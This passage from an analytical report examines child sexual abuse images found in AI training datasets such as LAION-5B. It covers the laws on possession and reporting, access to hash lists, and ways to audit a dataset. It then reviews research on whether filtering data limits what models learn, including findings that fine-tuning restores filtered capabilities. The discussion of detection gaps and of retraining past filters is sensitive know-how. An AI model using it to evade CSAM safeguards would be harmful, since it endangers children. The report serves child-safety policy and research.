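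$$\frac{3}{551}\times 1\text{ billion}\approx 5.4\text{ million}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{3}{172}\times 1\text{ billion}\approx 17\text{ million}$$

pictures, depending on which count we use. Both are small numbers for an image dataset.

A compiler therefore takes a legal risk if it keeps a suspicious picture to examine it, and so does an auditor who opens a link to see what is there. Some laws exempt people with an official role. In Germany, where LAION is based, the criminal code's exemption applies to people carrying out a task agreed with a competent public authority, or an official or professional duty. A German compiler could ask the police for such an agreement. American federal law has no similar exemption for researchers.

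### The duty to report and the missing duty to look

The federal duty to report abuse images is narrower than Thiel's comments to Hendrix suggested. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, it applies only to "providers", essentially organisations that let people communicate or store files online. A provider that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible, then store the reported material securely for a year. A provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $600,000 the first time it wilfully fails to report, and up to $850,000 after that.

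Hugging Face is very likely a provider, because it stores datasets for the public. Common Crawl probably isn't, since it publishes only its own files. A university probably counts as a provider for some purposes because it runs an email service, but it is unclear whether that extends to a research group's hard drives.

The statute also makes clear that providers don't have to search for anything. This gives hosts a reason not to scan their datasets, because they might find material they would have to report. Part of the reason for the rule is constitutional. If Congress ordered companies to scan their customers' files, courts might treat each scan as a warrantless government search and exclude the evidence. This is much less of a worry for pictures collected from public web pages, where nobody can expect privacy from a crawler, so Congress could probably require compilers to check them.

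Britain requires some online services to check for child sexual abuse images. The communications regulator, Ofcom, is extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, as IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports. Large platforms will also have to use tools that can detect previously unseen abuse images in content that users share publicly, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). Ofcom finalised those rules in November 2026, and they will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They cover services where users share content, so they might apply to a host like Hugging Face but not to a compiler that publishes only its own data.

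### Who can get a hash list

NCMEC, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) each keep hashes of known abuse images. Police forces have their own collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, which has millions of unique files. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that border officers can check a phone against this database in about 15 seconds without seeing any pictures.

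These organisations have good reasons to restrict their lists. An offender with a copy could find out which images the police already recognise. Perceptual hashes need even more care, because researchers have used software to reconstruct rough versions of pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes.

American law also limits what NCMEC can share and with whom. The U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements* (2021) lets NCMEC give providers hashes from companies' reports for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of stopping online child exploitation. NCMEC may not hand over the images themselves, and a provider that finds a match must still report it. Apart from providers, NCMEC can share information from these reports only with law enforcement or in response to legal process. A university laboratory or volunteer group that hosts nothing for the public might not qualify as a provider.

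In practice there is some flexibility. NCMEC gave Stanford's researchers access to a database of exact hashes, either because they qualified or because those hashes came from other sources. LAION received lists from C3P and the IWF in early 2024, but by then its dataset had become an international scandal. LAION apparently didn't ask in 2021, when it was an unknown group of volunteers, so we don't know how the charities would have answered.

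The lists were designed for social networks and other services that check what their users upload, not for dataset compilers. The IWF now offers small businesses a matching tool, which IWF's *Image Intercept* describes as a way to detect known abuse images "on your platform". The tool may help a small host more than a laboratory that wants to check a dataset once before releasing it.

### Three ways to check a dataset

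A compiler that cannot look at suspicious pictures has three main options:

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by a trusted organisation | The compiler sends its hashes or links to a child protection group, which returns the matches | The compiler never needs a hash list | It takes up a charity's staff and computers |
| Shared hashes | The organisation gives the compiler its list, and the compiler does the matching | It is fast, even for billions of records | Access is restricted, and exact hashes miss altered copies |
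| Remote scanning | The compiler sends links to a service such as PhotoDNA, which fetches and checks the pictures | It can recognise altered copies | It is slow and works only while the links do |

Stanford combined remote scanning with exact hashes, while LAION relied on shared hashes. The right choice depends largely on the size of the dataset. At PhotoDNA's default speed of five images a second, a collection of 700,000 pictures, about the size of NudeNet, would take

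$$\frac{700{,}000}{5\times 3{,}600}\approx 39\text{ hours}$$

while the 12.8 billion links in CommonPool would take about 81 years. Academic compilers with ordinary-sized datasets therefore have little excuse for skipping the check if they can get access to such a service. The compiler of a web-scale dataset needs shared hashes or a special arrangement.

All three methods are best used before publication, because the compiler can then leave out every match and no earlier version exists that would reveal which records it removed. Hash lists cover only known images, so a compiler that also wants to catch new ones needs a classifier. Someone with legal authority then has to confirm what the classifier flags. A protocol for developers and hosts from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the child safety group Thorn lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data among the "unresolved technical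 challenges", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

### Britain's power to authorise testing

A developer that tests whether its image generator can produce abuse images can end up creating one. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could be prosecuted for this.

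The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to give authorised testers a defence. That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but no tester is protected until the government writes regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the Secretary of State then authorises that tester. As of early December, the government did not appear to have made any regulations.

AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities like the IWF. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the scheme's cost. The government could also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions of an authorisation. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that ministers wanted this option in case an authorised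 tester seriously failed to follow the safety rules.

The defence probably won't help someone who wants to check a dataset. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to create illegal material or could be used to create it. A person who scans LAION-5B is checking whether it already contains illegal pictures. The Act also covers activities "in connection with" testing, so a tester could argue that this includes examining a model's training data. The regulations could easily settle this.

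The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or supply an AI model optimised to make CSAM. According to the government's factsheet, this will not criminalise AI developers. The offence should therefore not cover an ordinary model whose training data happened to include abuse images.

### Bills and proposals in the United States

Congress has considered abuse images in training data but has not created a duty to screen for them. Pfefferkorn's January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* mentions an unnamed Senate bill about keeping CSAM out of AI models. The description fits the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025. The act would have the national standards agency, NIST, write a framework for detecting, removing and reporting such material in training datasets.

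Pfefferkorn brings up the bill because its press release relied on a misunderstanding. The release cited a sharp rise in reports of AI-generated abuse images, but most of those reports came from Amazon's scans of its own training data and involved no AI-generated images. The bill's main idea is still sound, since keeping known abuse images out of training data is worthwhile however many AI-generated ones there are.

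The U.S. Senate's *STOP CSAM Act of 2025* (2025), a better-known bill, got through committee with an amendment. It aims to support victims and hold technology companies accountable, and mainly concerns online services. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Researchers have also proposed a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would help many kinds of research, but a company cannot protect researchers from criminal prosecution. For CSAM, that protection would have to come from Congress or the Justice Department. The department adopted a similar policy in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to bring hacking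 charges over good-faith security research.

### Should auditors have immunity?

The best argument for immunity is that current law discouraged people from counting the abuse images in LAION-5B. Fear of prosecution wasn't the only reason the count was delayed, but it gave careful researchers a good excuse to stay away, while offenders could ignore the law and search the same public list.

The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* generally protects providers from lawsuits and prosecution for making the required reports or preserving the material. A university that isn't a provider gets no such protection when it reports voluntarily. It seems odd that a large company has more protection than a small laboratory when both report responsibly.

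One argument against immunity is that offenders would claim to be auditors. In a British case from 2000, for example, a university lecturer with abuse images on a work computer said they were for research. The court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason to possess such images but said courts should be sceptical of the claim. Immunity could also lead to more copies of the images in more places, and every additional viewer intrudes further on the child. If immunity covered compilers too broadly, they might publish datasets before checking them.

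Stanford's researchers never looked at the images in their study, so an auditor doesn't need permission to view or collect them. But the researchers already had access to PhotoDNA and got help from several child protection organisations, and most universities have no such connections.

A narrow immunity would probably be best. It could protect people who compute hashes, send hashes or links to a recognised child protection organisation, and lock away or delete the matches. Auditors would have to register before they began, so that nobody could falsely claim after an arrest to have been doing research. Viewing images would remain a job for organisations like C3P. The immunity would not protect a compiler for publishing an unchecked dataset.

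### What the Canadian Centre recommends

After finding abuse images in NudeNet, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection made four recommendations in October 2025. They have had mixed results.

The first is that people who distribute or use training datasets should take steps to make sure the datasets contain no abuse material, with help from an organisation that can verify images if necessary. LAION had already done this for Re-LAION-5B. Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, had also signed up to child safety principles that cover training data, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. Hugging Face helped write the paper behind the principles but was not among the signatories that Thorn listed. The principles are voluntary, and most of the signatories are developers. Academic Torrents removed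 the NudeNet images when C3P sent it a notice, but that is different from checking a dataset before offering it.

C3P also wants distributors of datasets and models to give users a way to report illegal content. Such a tool is of little use unless someone reads the reports promptly. Hugging Face had one before C3P asked, but a 2022 complaint about LAION-5B went unanswered for seven months.

C3P's third recommendation is that research ethics boards ask where a project's data comes from and require reasonable steps to keep out abuse material and protect children's privacy. There is no sign that boards have widely adopted this. Many never review such projects, because ethics rules in the United States and Canada exempt much research on publicly available information. A university could fix this without waiting for new rules, for example by requiring a short data check before anyone downloads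 a large image collection onto its servers.

Finally, C3P asks governments to regulate AI so that it is developed and used ethically. Britain's 2026 Act partly does this, but it focuses on what models can produce and does not require compilers to check their data.

### What a university can do with an old copy

Suppose an American university finds that a research group downloaded 100 million random pictures from LAION-5B in 2022 and never deleted them. At the rates Stanford found, those pictures would include about 17 validated and 55 suspected abuse images. None of the university's options is completely safe, but some are much better than others.

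1. **Lock the folder.** The university should stop everyone from opening the pictures or searching the captions for suspicious words. Opening an image to see whether it is illegal could itself be a crime.
2. **Separate the list from the pictures.** The original list contains only links and captions, so keeping it is probably not possession of CSAM. Sharing it is riskier. Thiel told Hendrix that he was unsure of the legal status of publishing a few thousand links to abuse images. The university can delete the list and request the cleaned one from LAION.
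3. **Delete without looking.** The safest course is to delete the whole folder and its backups. If the group still needs the data, the university can clean it by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B. This would remove about 5.5% of the folder, or 5.5 million pictures, nearly all of them legal. Unknown abuse images could remain.
4. **Call a lawyer before deleting a confirmed match.** If a hash check has already identified a particular picture, the university may have to report it to NCMEC and preserve it. Its lawyers should speak to NCMEC or the police first.

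The law is unsettled at several of these steps. Prosecutors must prove that the university knew it possessed abuse images, and no court appears to have decided whether knowing that a few are probably hidden among 100 million pictures is enough. Thiel said that the laws were written for more intentional possession and that "nobody's quite sure" how they apply to a case like this.

The defence for fewer than three items is also uncertain. American courts have disagreed about whether an item is a single file or the whole drive, and a related offence counts each image separately. If each file counts as an item, the university has too many images to use the defence, even if it deletes them the same day. A prosecutor would be very unlikely to charge a university that deleted them that quickly, but the university would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion.

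British law has a defence for people who have not seen an image and had no reason to suspect it was illegal. Since Stanford's report in December 2023, a British university that knows it has a large, uncleaned copy of LAION-5B would find it hard to claim that it had no reason for suspicion. It could argue that it had a legitimate reason to keep the images until it could delete them, but it should delete them quickly.

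## How much does changing the data change what a model learns?

The effect depends on how much of the material on a subject is removed. Researchers have trained language models without texts on one branch of biology, and the models showed almost no knowledge of it, even after some later attempts to teach them. Removing a few thousand images or one newspaper's articles does much less, because a model can usually learn the same thing from the remaining data. A compiler is a chokepoint only if changes to its dataset reach the models, and even changes that do can make little difference to what a model can do.

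### Two ways to learn to draw something

An image generator can learn to draw a wheelbarrow from thousands of captioned pictures of wheelbarrows. It can also combine things it learned separately. Stable Diffusion can draw an astronaut riding a horse, although nobody has photographed one, because its training data had plenty of pictures of both astronauts and horses.

A model may learn to generate CSAM from abuse images themselves. But Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing those images is not enough, because a model may still be able to combine ordinary pictures of children with legal pornography. LAION's hash matching addresses only the abuse images. Preventing the combination would require removing nearly all the pictures of children or nearly all the sexual ones.

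### A few thousand images among billions

Stanford's 3,226 suspected abuse images were a tiny part of LAION-5B, and some rough arithmetic shows how rarely a model would have met one. The first stage of Stable Diffusion's training had 237,000 steps with 2,048 images each, or about 485 million images. At Stanford's rate of 551 suspected images per billion, these would include

$$485\text{ million}\times\frac{551}{1\text{ billion}}\approx 267$$

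suspected abuse images. LAION tagged about 3% of its dataset as sexual, which would be 15 million of the 485 million. Creţu and colleagues estimate that 7% of the pictures in CC3M, a smaller web collection, show children. At that rate, Stable Diffusion would have seen 34 million pictures of children in this stage.

Stanford's count was a minimum, and the first stage used only the English part of the dataset, so the real numbers may be rather different. But even with five times as many abuse images, the model would have seen about 11,000 legal sexual pictures and 25,000 pictures of children for each abuse image. The model could therefore probably have made abuse images even if its data had contained none.

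We still can't conclude that the abuse images had no effect. In 2025 Sahil Verma and colleagues estimated that image generators need only a few hundred pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, to imitate that person or work. The abuse images showed many different children, so the estimate doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that a few hundred pictures can matter in a dataset of billions.

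Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the abuse images in LAION-5B. The obvious experiment would be to train one model with them and one without, then compare what the two produce. Anyone who did this would have to possess abuse images and make new ones, which is a crime in most countries. Thiel thought the images had probably influenced the models to some extent, and was especially worried about those that appeared several times, but did not test this.

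A model may memorise images that are repeated in its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test of an early version of the company's image generator, in which staff generated pictures from 50,000 captions in the training data. They found a few hundred copies of training images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI then removed duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, trained a new model, and found no copies when it repeated the test.

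One fairly certain benefit of removing known images of real children's abuse from training data is that the model can't memorise and reproduce them. This matters a lot to the children in the pictures, even if it does little to limit what else the model can make.

### The first filtered image generators

Before training DALL·E 2, which it released in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data. It trained classifiers to recognise these images, starting with a few hundred labelled examples and then asking people to label the difficult cases. The classifiers were set to catch nearly all such images. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI preferred to remove too much because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget.

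To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or violent pictures, the filtered version generally produced less explicit or violent ones, though OpenAI gave no figures. It also produced almost only pictures of men when prompted with "a ceo". The filter had removed 14% of the captions with the word "woman" but only 6% of those with "man", probably in part because the web has more sexualised pictures of women.

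OpenAI corrected most of this by weighting some of the remaining pictures more heavily. For example, if a filter removes 75% of the dogs in a dataset and 50% of the cats, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and targeted narrower categories. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* acknowledges that the classifier itself may have learned a bias against pictures of women.

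Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on a filtered version of LAION-5B. It dropped every picture that scored above 0.1 on the unsafe-content scores LAION had published with the dataset. Users complained that the model drew people badly, because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained in the last stage with a cutoff of 0.98. LAION's list and scores were the same for both versions, so the developer alone decided how much sexual material the model learned from. According to Creţu and colleagues, other researchers later showed that Stable Diffusion 2 models could still produce sexually explicit pictures.

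### Can a filter prevent the combination?

Thorn and other child safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether this would work. They couldn't lawfully use abuse images, so they chose a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed images of children from the training data, left in images of glasses, and checked whether the model could still generate a child wearing glasses.

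The first difficulty was finding the children. Of more than 20 automatic methods, the best found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, and it wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't. If 7% of the English part of LAION-5B shows children, a filter this good would still leave

$$2.3\text{ billion}\times 0.07\times 0.06\approx 10\text{ million}$$

pictures of them.

The team then trained models of Stable Diffusion's design on two datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34 million, with and without the filter. Volunteers and paid raters judged the results. Filtering made it harder to get a child wearing glasses, but 12 attempts at most gave a 95% chance of at least one. If $r$ is the chance of success on each attempt, then

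$$1-(1-r)^{12}\geq 0.95$$

so $r$ was at least 22%. The children that the filtered models drew looked six or more years older. Filtering also affected innocent requests. One filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, and both drew older women when asked for a mother.

Further training removed nearly all of the difference. To find out whether a perfect filter would hold up better, the team used a Pokémon character that did not exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out. At first, the model could not draw the character, however the team described it. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw it wearing glasses in most attempts. The team concluded that filtering out images of children gives limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none when anyone can download and retrain it.

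A child wearing glasses is only a rough substitute for an abuse image, as Creţu and colleagues acknowledge, and their models were small. The researchers expect that larger datasets would make the combination easier, because more children would slip through the filter. They did not test removing the sexual pictures and keeping the children. LAION did this for Re-LAION-5B-research-safe and removed 3% of the dataset, whereas the child filter removed 27%. Removing sexual pictures is probably the better option for a compiler, although Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that it won't work completely.

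### Removing a subject from text

Filters have worked much better on scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts that might help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on related but fairly harmless facts.

The strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

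The filtered models did no better than guessing on the stricter of two tests, and their scores on other subjects did not drop. The team then trained them on the missing material for 10,000 more steps, using about 300 million tokens, but they still did not catch up with the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

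This is impressive, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that it "is not a very large amount". The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when the relevant text was in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may be able to answer them too.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data while trying to keep biology, for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. When whole documents were removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When only the medical words and phrases were hidden, it did about as well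 as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both filters worked better on larger models.

The results on later training are less encouraging for removing whole documents. To catch up, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as one that had learned medicine and then gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure. Hiding passages instead raised this to 13 times.

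Filtering does far more for biology than for pictures of children. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, whereas novels and recipes don't contain what it would need to work out a laboratory technique. The ability to make abuse images is more like toxicity in this respect, because its parts are all over the legal data, although a particular victim's face is more like a fact, since it appears in only a few pictures.

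### Leaving out websites that opted out

Publishers mostly want their articles out of the training data, whatever that does to the model. Developers have often argued that they need the text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much developers would lose without it. They took FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from Common Crawl, and removed every website that was blocking AI crawlers in its robots.txt file by January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each version.

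| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---:|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without websites that opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

The differences are too small to be meaningful, but the team did find a loss in medicine. When it put the blocked medical websites back near the end of a longer training run, the score on one set of medical questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on another set, which also covered science, rose from 44.5 to 46.9. These models were small, and the loss may be greater in larger ones.

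If honoring opt-outs harms a model this little, developers have little excuse for ignoring them. But the same results are discouraging for a publisher who hopes a model will know less without its work. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 words with articles from The New York Times. Filtering removed the newspaper's own website, but this lowered the share only to 0.267%, a drop of about a quarter. Many of the remaining documents were copies on other websites. On questions about the newspaper's articles, the model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%. The filtered model also repeated slightly less of the newspaper's text word for word, which matters for copyright.

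### Using only openly licensed text

A stricter approach is to leave out everything whose owner has not given permission in advance. The makers of *The Common Pile v0.1* did this with 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents and program code. To test the collection, they trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The smaller run compares with Meta's first LLaMA model of the same size as follows:

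| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | LLaMA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 |
| How an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 |
| Practical household knowledge (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 |

The Comma model trained on 2 trillion tokens averaged 57.4 across benchmarks, against 55.8 for Llama 2. Comma does well on academic and programming topics but poorly on everyday common sense. Its makers think its training data lacks personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. Few people who write personal blogs publish them under an open licence.

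LLaMA dates from early 2023, so Comma's makers had two more years to learn from other people's work. For a fairer test, in which only the data differed, the team trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The openly licensed text scored 40.8 on average, and FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered version of Common Crawl, scored 43.7. Leaving out unlicensed text therefore lowered performance moderately at this scale.

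The loss in performance is likely to grow with the model, because the collection is small. Cleaning shrank it from 8 terabytes to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens. The 2-trillion-token run already went through some sources 16 times, and a run as long as Marin's latest would go through the whole cleaned collection about 39 times. Earlier research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size to Comma that learned from 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests. Some of that lead may come from better methods, but the amount of text must explain a good part of it.

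### What undoes a change at the source

Anyone who can download a model and get the data that was filtered out of its training can undo the filtering by training the model on that data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, compared filtered and unfiltered models that predict how proteins behave. On viral proteins, the filtered model's predictions matched laboratory results less well, scoring 0.116 lower on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. After further training on the withheld data, there was no measurable gap. This kind of filtering lasts longer when the withheld data is hard to get, but web pages that stay in Common Crawl's archive are easy to get.

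Researchers are looking for ways to make retraining harder. *DETER* (2026) proposes using the unwanted texts during training to push the model away from learning them, instead of filtering them out. Only a developer can do this, and it requires texts that a compiler might have deleted.

A developer may also get the same material elsewhere, from a copy on another website, another dataset, its own crawler or a licence.

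Finally, developers change their filters, as Stability AI did within two weeks, and they may have growing reasons to loosen them. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that for language models "no filter can be the best filter". That finding is about low-quality text, and a developer could drop its quality filter while keeping one for illegal or private material. But a looser quality filter would still bring back some discarded pages.

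Other developers add filters. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model whose makers took Hugging Face's FineWeb datasets and removed text from websites that had since blocked AI crawlers. The makers of another model removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from all the text in its main training stage, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### A compiler's filter and a developer's filter

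When a compiler removes something from a dataset, everyone who downloads it later gets the cleaner version, including small teams that would never have built a filter themselves. This works well for known abuse images because no developer has a legitimate use for them. But it doesn't help with models that have already been trained, such as the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still in circulation.

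A developer's filter affects only that developer's models, but it can cover every source they learn from. The developer can also train two small models, as OpenAI did, to see whether the filter works and whether it causes other problems. A compiler can run such tests too, as the makers of the Common Pile did, but it doesn't know what other data each developer will add. If the compiler removes the sexual pictures and a developer adds them back from another dataset, the model can again combine what it learns from them with what it learns from the pictures of children.

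Developers can also filter more precisely than dataset compilers. In Rathi and Radford's best-performing methods, the software hides medical passages during training and keeps the rest of the document. A compiler that deletes the whole document gets a weaker effect and removes harmless text for everyone who uses the dataset. Compilers also have users with conflicting needs, which is why Common Crawl leaves most filtering to its users.

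A developer can respect more opt-outs than Common Crawl does. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) surveyed 3.4 million websites in several European countries' domains and found that 1.3% had opted out of AI training. Among those that opted out by naming crawlers in robots.txt, the share that also blocked Common Crawl's CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The rest had objected to AI companies' crawlers but could still end up in Common Crawl's archive. A developer that checks for all AI opt-outs, as the makers of Apertus did, would exclude them.

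Outsiders can check a compiler's filter more easily than a model developer's, because they can download the compiler's dataset. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had explained exactly what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they knew the filter had worked.

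## Is it fair to hold open compilers responsible?

It is fair to hold a compiler responsible for what it chose to publish, especially known abuse images that it could have screened out. Blaming it for what developers later did with its data is less fair, and so is questioning only the groups whose data outsiders can inspect. AI companies give compilers money and computing power, but there is no good evidence that the companies control the compilers.

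### What the compilers chose to do

LAION's volunteers designed the method that selected the images, though they didn't pick each one themselves, and the method heavily favoured some websites. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* counts nearly 155 million entries from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify, which runs online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing slides. These sites have many images and present them in a way that suited LAION's method.

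LAION also left violent pictures in on purpose. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said the group could have filtered them out but kept them to speed up work on software that detects violence, according to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher’s free database*, a reprint of a Bloomberg profile from April 2023. That is a sensible reason for a research dataset, but LAION can't very well say that it merely passed on whatever was on the web when it made choices like this.

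LAION chose to publish without checking the images against hash lists, although its machines were already downloading every picture. Publication then multiplied the harm. A company that trains on an abuse image in private makes one more copy of it, whereas LAION gave the links to everyone who downloaded its list. People had downloaded it thousands of times by April 2023. If only 100 of them fetched all the pictures, they would have made about 100,000 new copies of the 1,008 instances that outside bodies validated.

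Compilers often answer that the material was already public. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that anything freely available online is fair game. Tobitt reports that Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, told The Atlantic that publishers shouldn't have put their content on the internet if they didn't want it there. This argument is stronger against newspapers, which chose to publish their articles, than against an abused child or a toddler whose relatives posted a family photograph, because neither child chose to put the picture online.

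### What counts in their favour

LAION was a high school teacher and a small team of unpaid volunteers. Schuhmann put its budget at perhaps $10,000. Common Crawl is small too, but it pays its leaders. In 2024, Skrenta received $179,211 and the chief technology officer $173,283, out of total spending of $1.3 million, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces American nonprofits' tax returns. A group of that size might struggle to rewrite its archive, but it can tell publishers accurately what it has and hasn't removed.

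LAION's failure also looks less unusual beside what richer organisations were doing. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at the child safety group Thorn, told Bloomberg that technology companies had only recently begun to examine their training data for abuse images (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of a January 2026 Bloomberg report). LAION therefore seems to have skipped a check in 2021 that many companies with large legal departments were also skipping, although those companies were not giving their data to the public.

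Compilers' defenders also argue that criticism penalises openness. David Thiel, who found the images, expected people to treat his report as proof that open models were the problem. He told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because the developers had been transparent about their training data, and that outsiders should be able to audit closed collections too. He said newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some ways, but that the developers had disclosed less about the training.

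Suppose two datasets have the same fault, and being found out would cost either compiler $1 million. If outsiders have a 90% chance of finding the fault in the open dataset and a 5% chance in the closed one, the expected costs are $900,000 and $50,000. The open compiler therefore has an incentive to close its dataset, which would lower its expected cost by $850,000 without fixing the fault.

When companies keep their collections closed, the public depends on leaks to learn what is in them. Drop Site News' *A New List Reveals Top Websites Meta Is Scraping* describes a leaked list of roughly 6 million websites, including revenge porn sites, from which Meta reportedly collected training data. Nobody outside Meta can check which pages from those sites it used to train a model, or whether it filtered the data first.

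This is a good argument for examining closed collections as well, but it doesn't excuse LAION for not running the check. Stanford researchers could find the abuse images because the dataset was open, which also meant that anyone could download the links to them.

### Amazon's 380,000 reports

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC, the American reporting centre, received 485,000 reports of abuse material that companies had marked as related to generative AI. Amazon filed about 380,000 of them, or 78%. Many people assumed the reports were about AI-generated images. The New York Times corrected its story the next day to say that the total also included attempts to make such images, but according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the correction still didn't describe what had happened.

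Bloomberg found the explanation six months later. Amazon had been comparing its AI training data with hashes of known abuse images and reporting the matches. Amazon said it removed the files before training and that 99.97% of the reports came from "non-proprietary training data", which it had obtained from outside sources. In all of 2025, NCMEC counted more than a million AI-related reports, most of them from Amazon, up from 67,000 from all companies in 2024.

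Amazon's 380,000 reports are about 170 times LAION's 2,236 matching links, but the two numbers measure different things:

| | Amazon, first half of 2025 | LAION, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reports to NCMEC | Different links in one dataset |
| Amount of data checked | Unknown | About 5.85 billion links |
| Matching | Loose, with many false positives | Exact hashes |
| Timing of removal | Before training | Two years after publication |

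The biggest obstacle is that Amazon has not said how much data it checked. LAION's matches come to 382 per billion links. For Amazon's data to have the same rate, it would have had to check

$$\frac{380{,}000}{382}\times 1\text{ billion}\approx 995\text{ billion}$$

files, if every report was correct and covered one file. If nine in ten were false alarms, about 100 billion files would give the same rate. We don't know either number, so we can't say whose data was worse. Amazon may also have reported the same picture several times if it appeared in several datasets, and some of those datasets may have come from open compilers.

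The false positives come from a setting that Amazon chose. Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" so as not to miss anything. An exact hash has no threshold, so Amazon was presumably using perceptual hashes, which match when only a few digits differ. A toy hash of nine digits, each 0 or 1, has 512 possible codes. If the software accepts up to one wrong digit, 10 codes match a given image, or 2%. If it accepts up to three, 130 codes match, or 25%. A looser setting catches more altered copies of abuse images but also many more harmless pictures. Real hashes are much longer, so their error rates are far lower, but the trade-off is the same.

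NCMEC could do nothing with the reports. It told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file, its hash value or where Amazon had found it. It also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Amazon told Bloomberg that it didn't have the necessary details because of how it sourced the data. That might explain the missing web addresses but not the missing hashes, since Amazon's software must have computed a hash to find each match.

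Stanford's researchers could do more for the children pictured in LAION-5B because they could pass on the links LAION had published. NCMEC could not tell from Amazon's reports whether a picture was still online.

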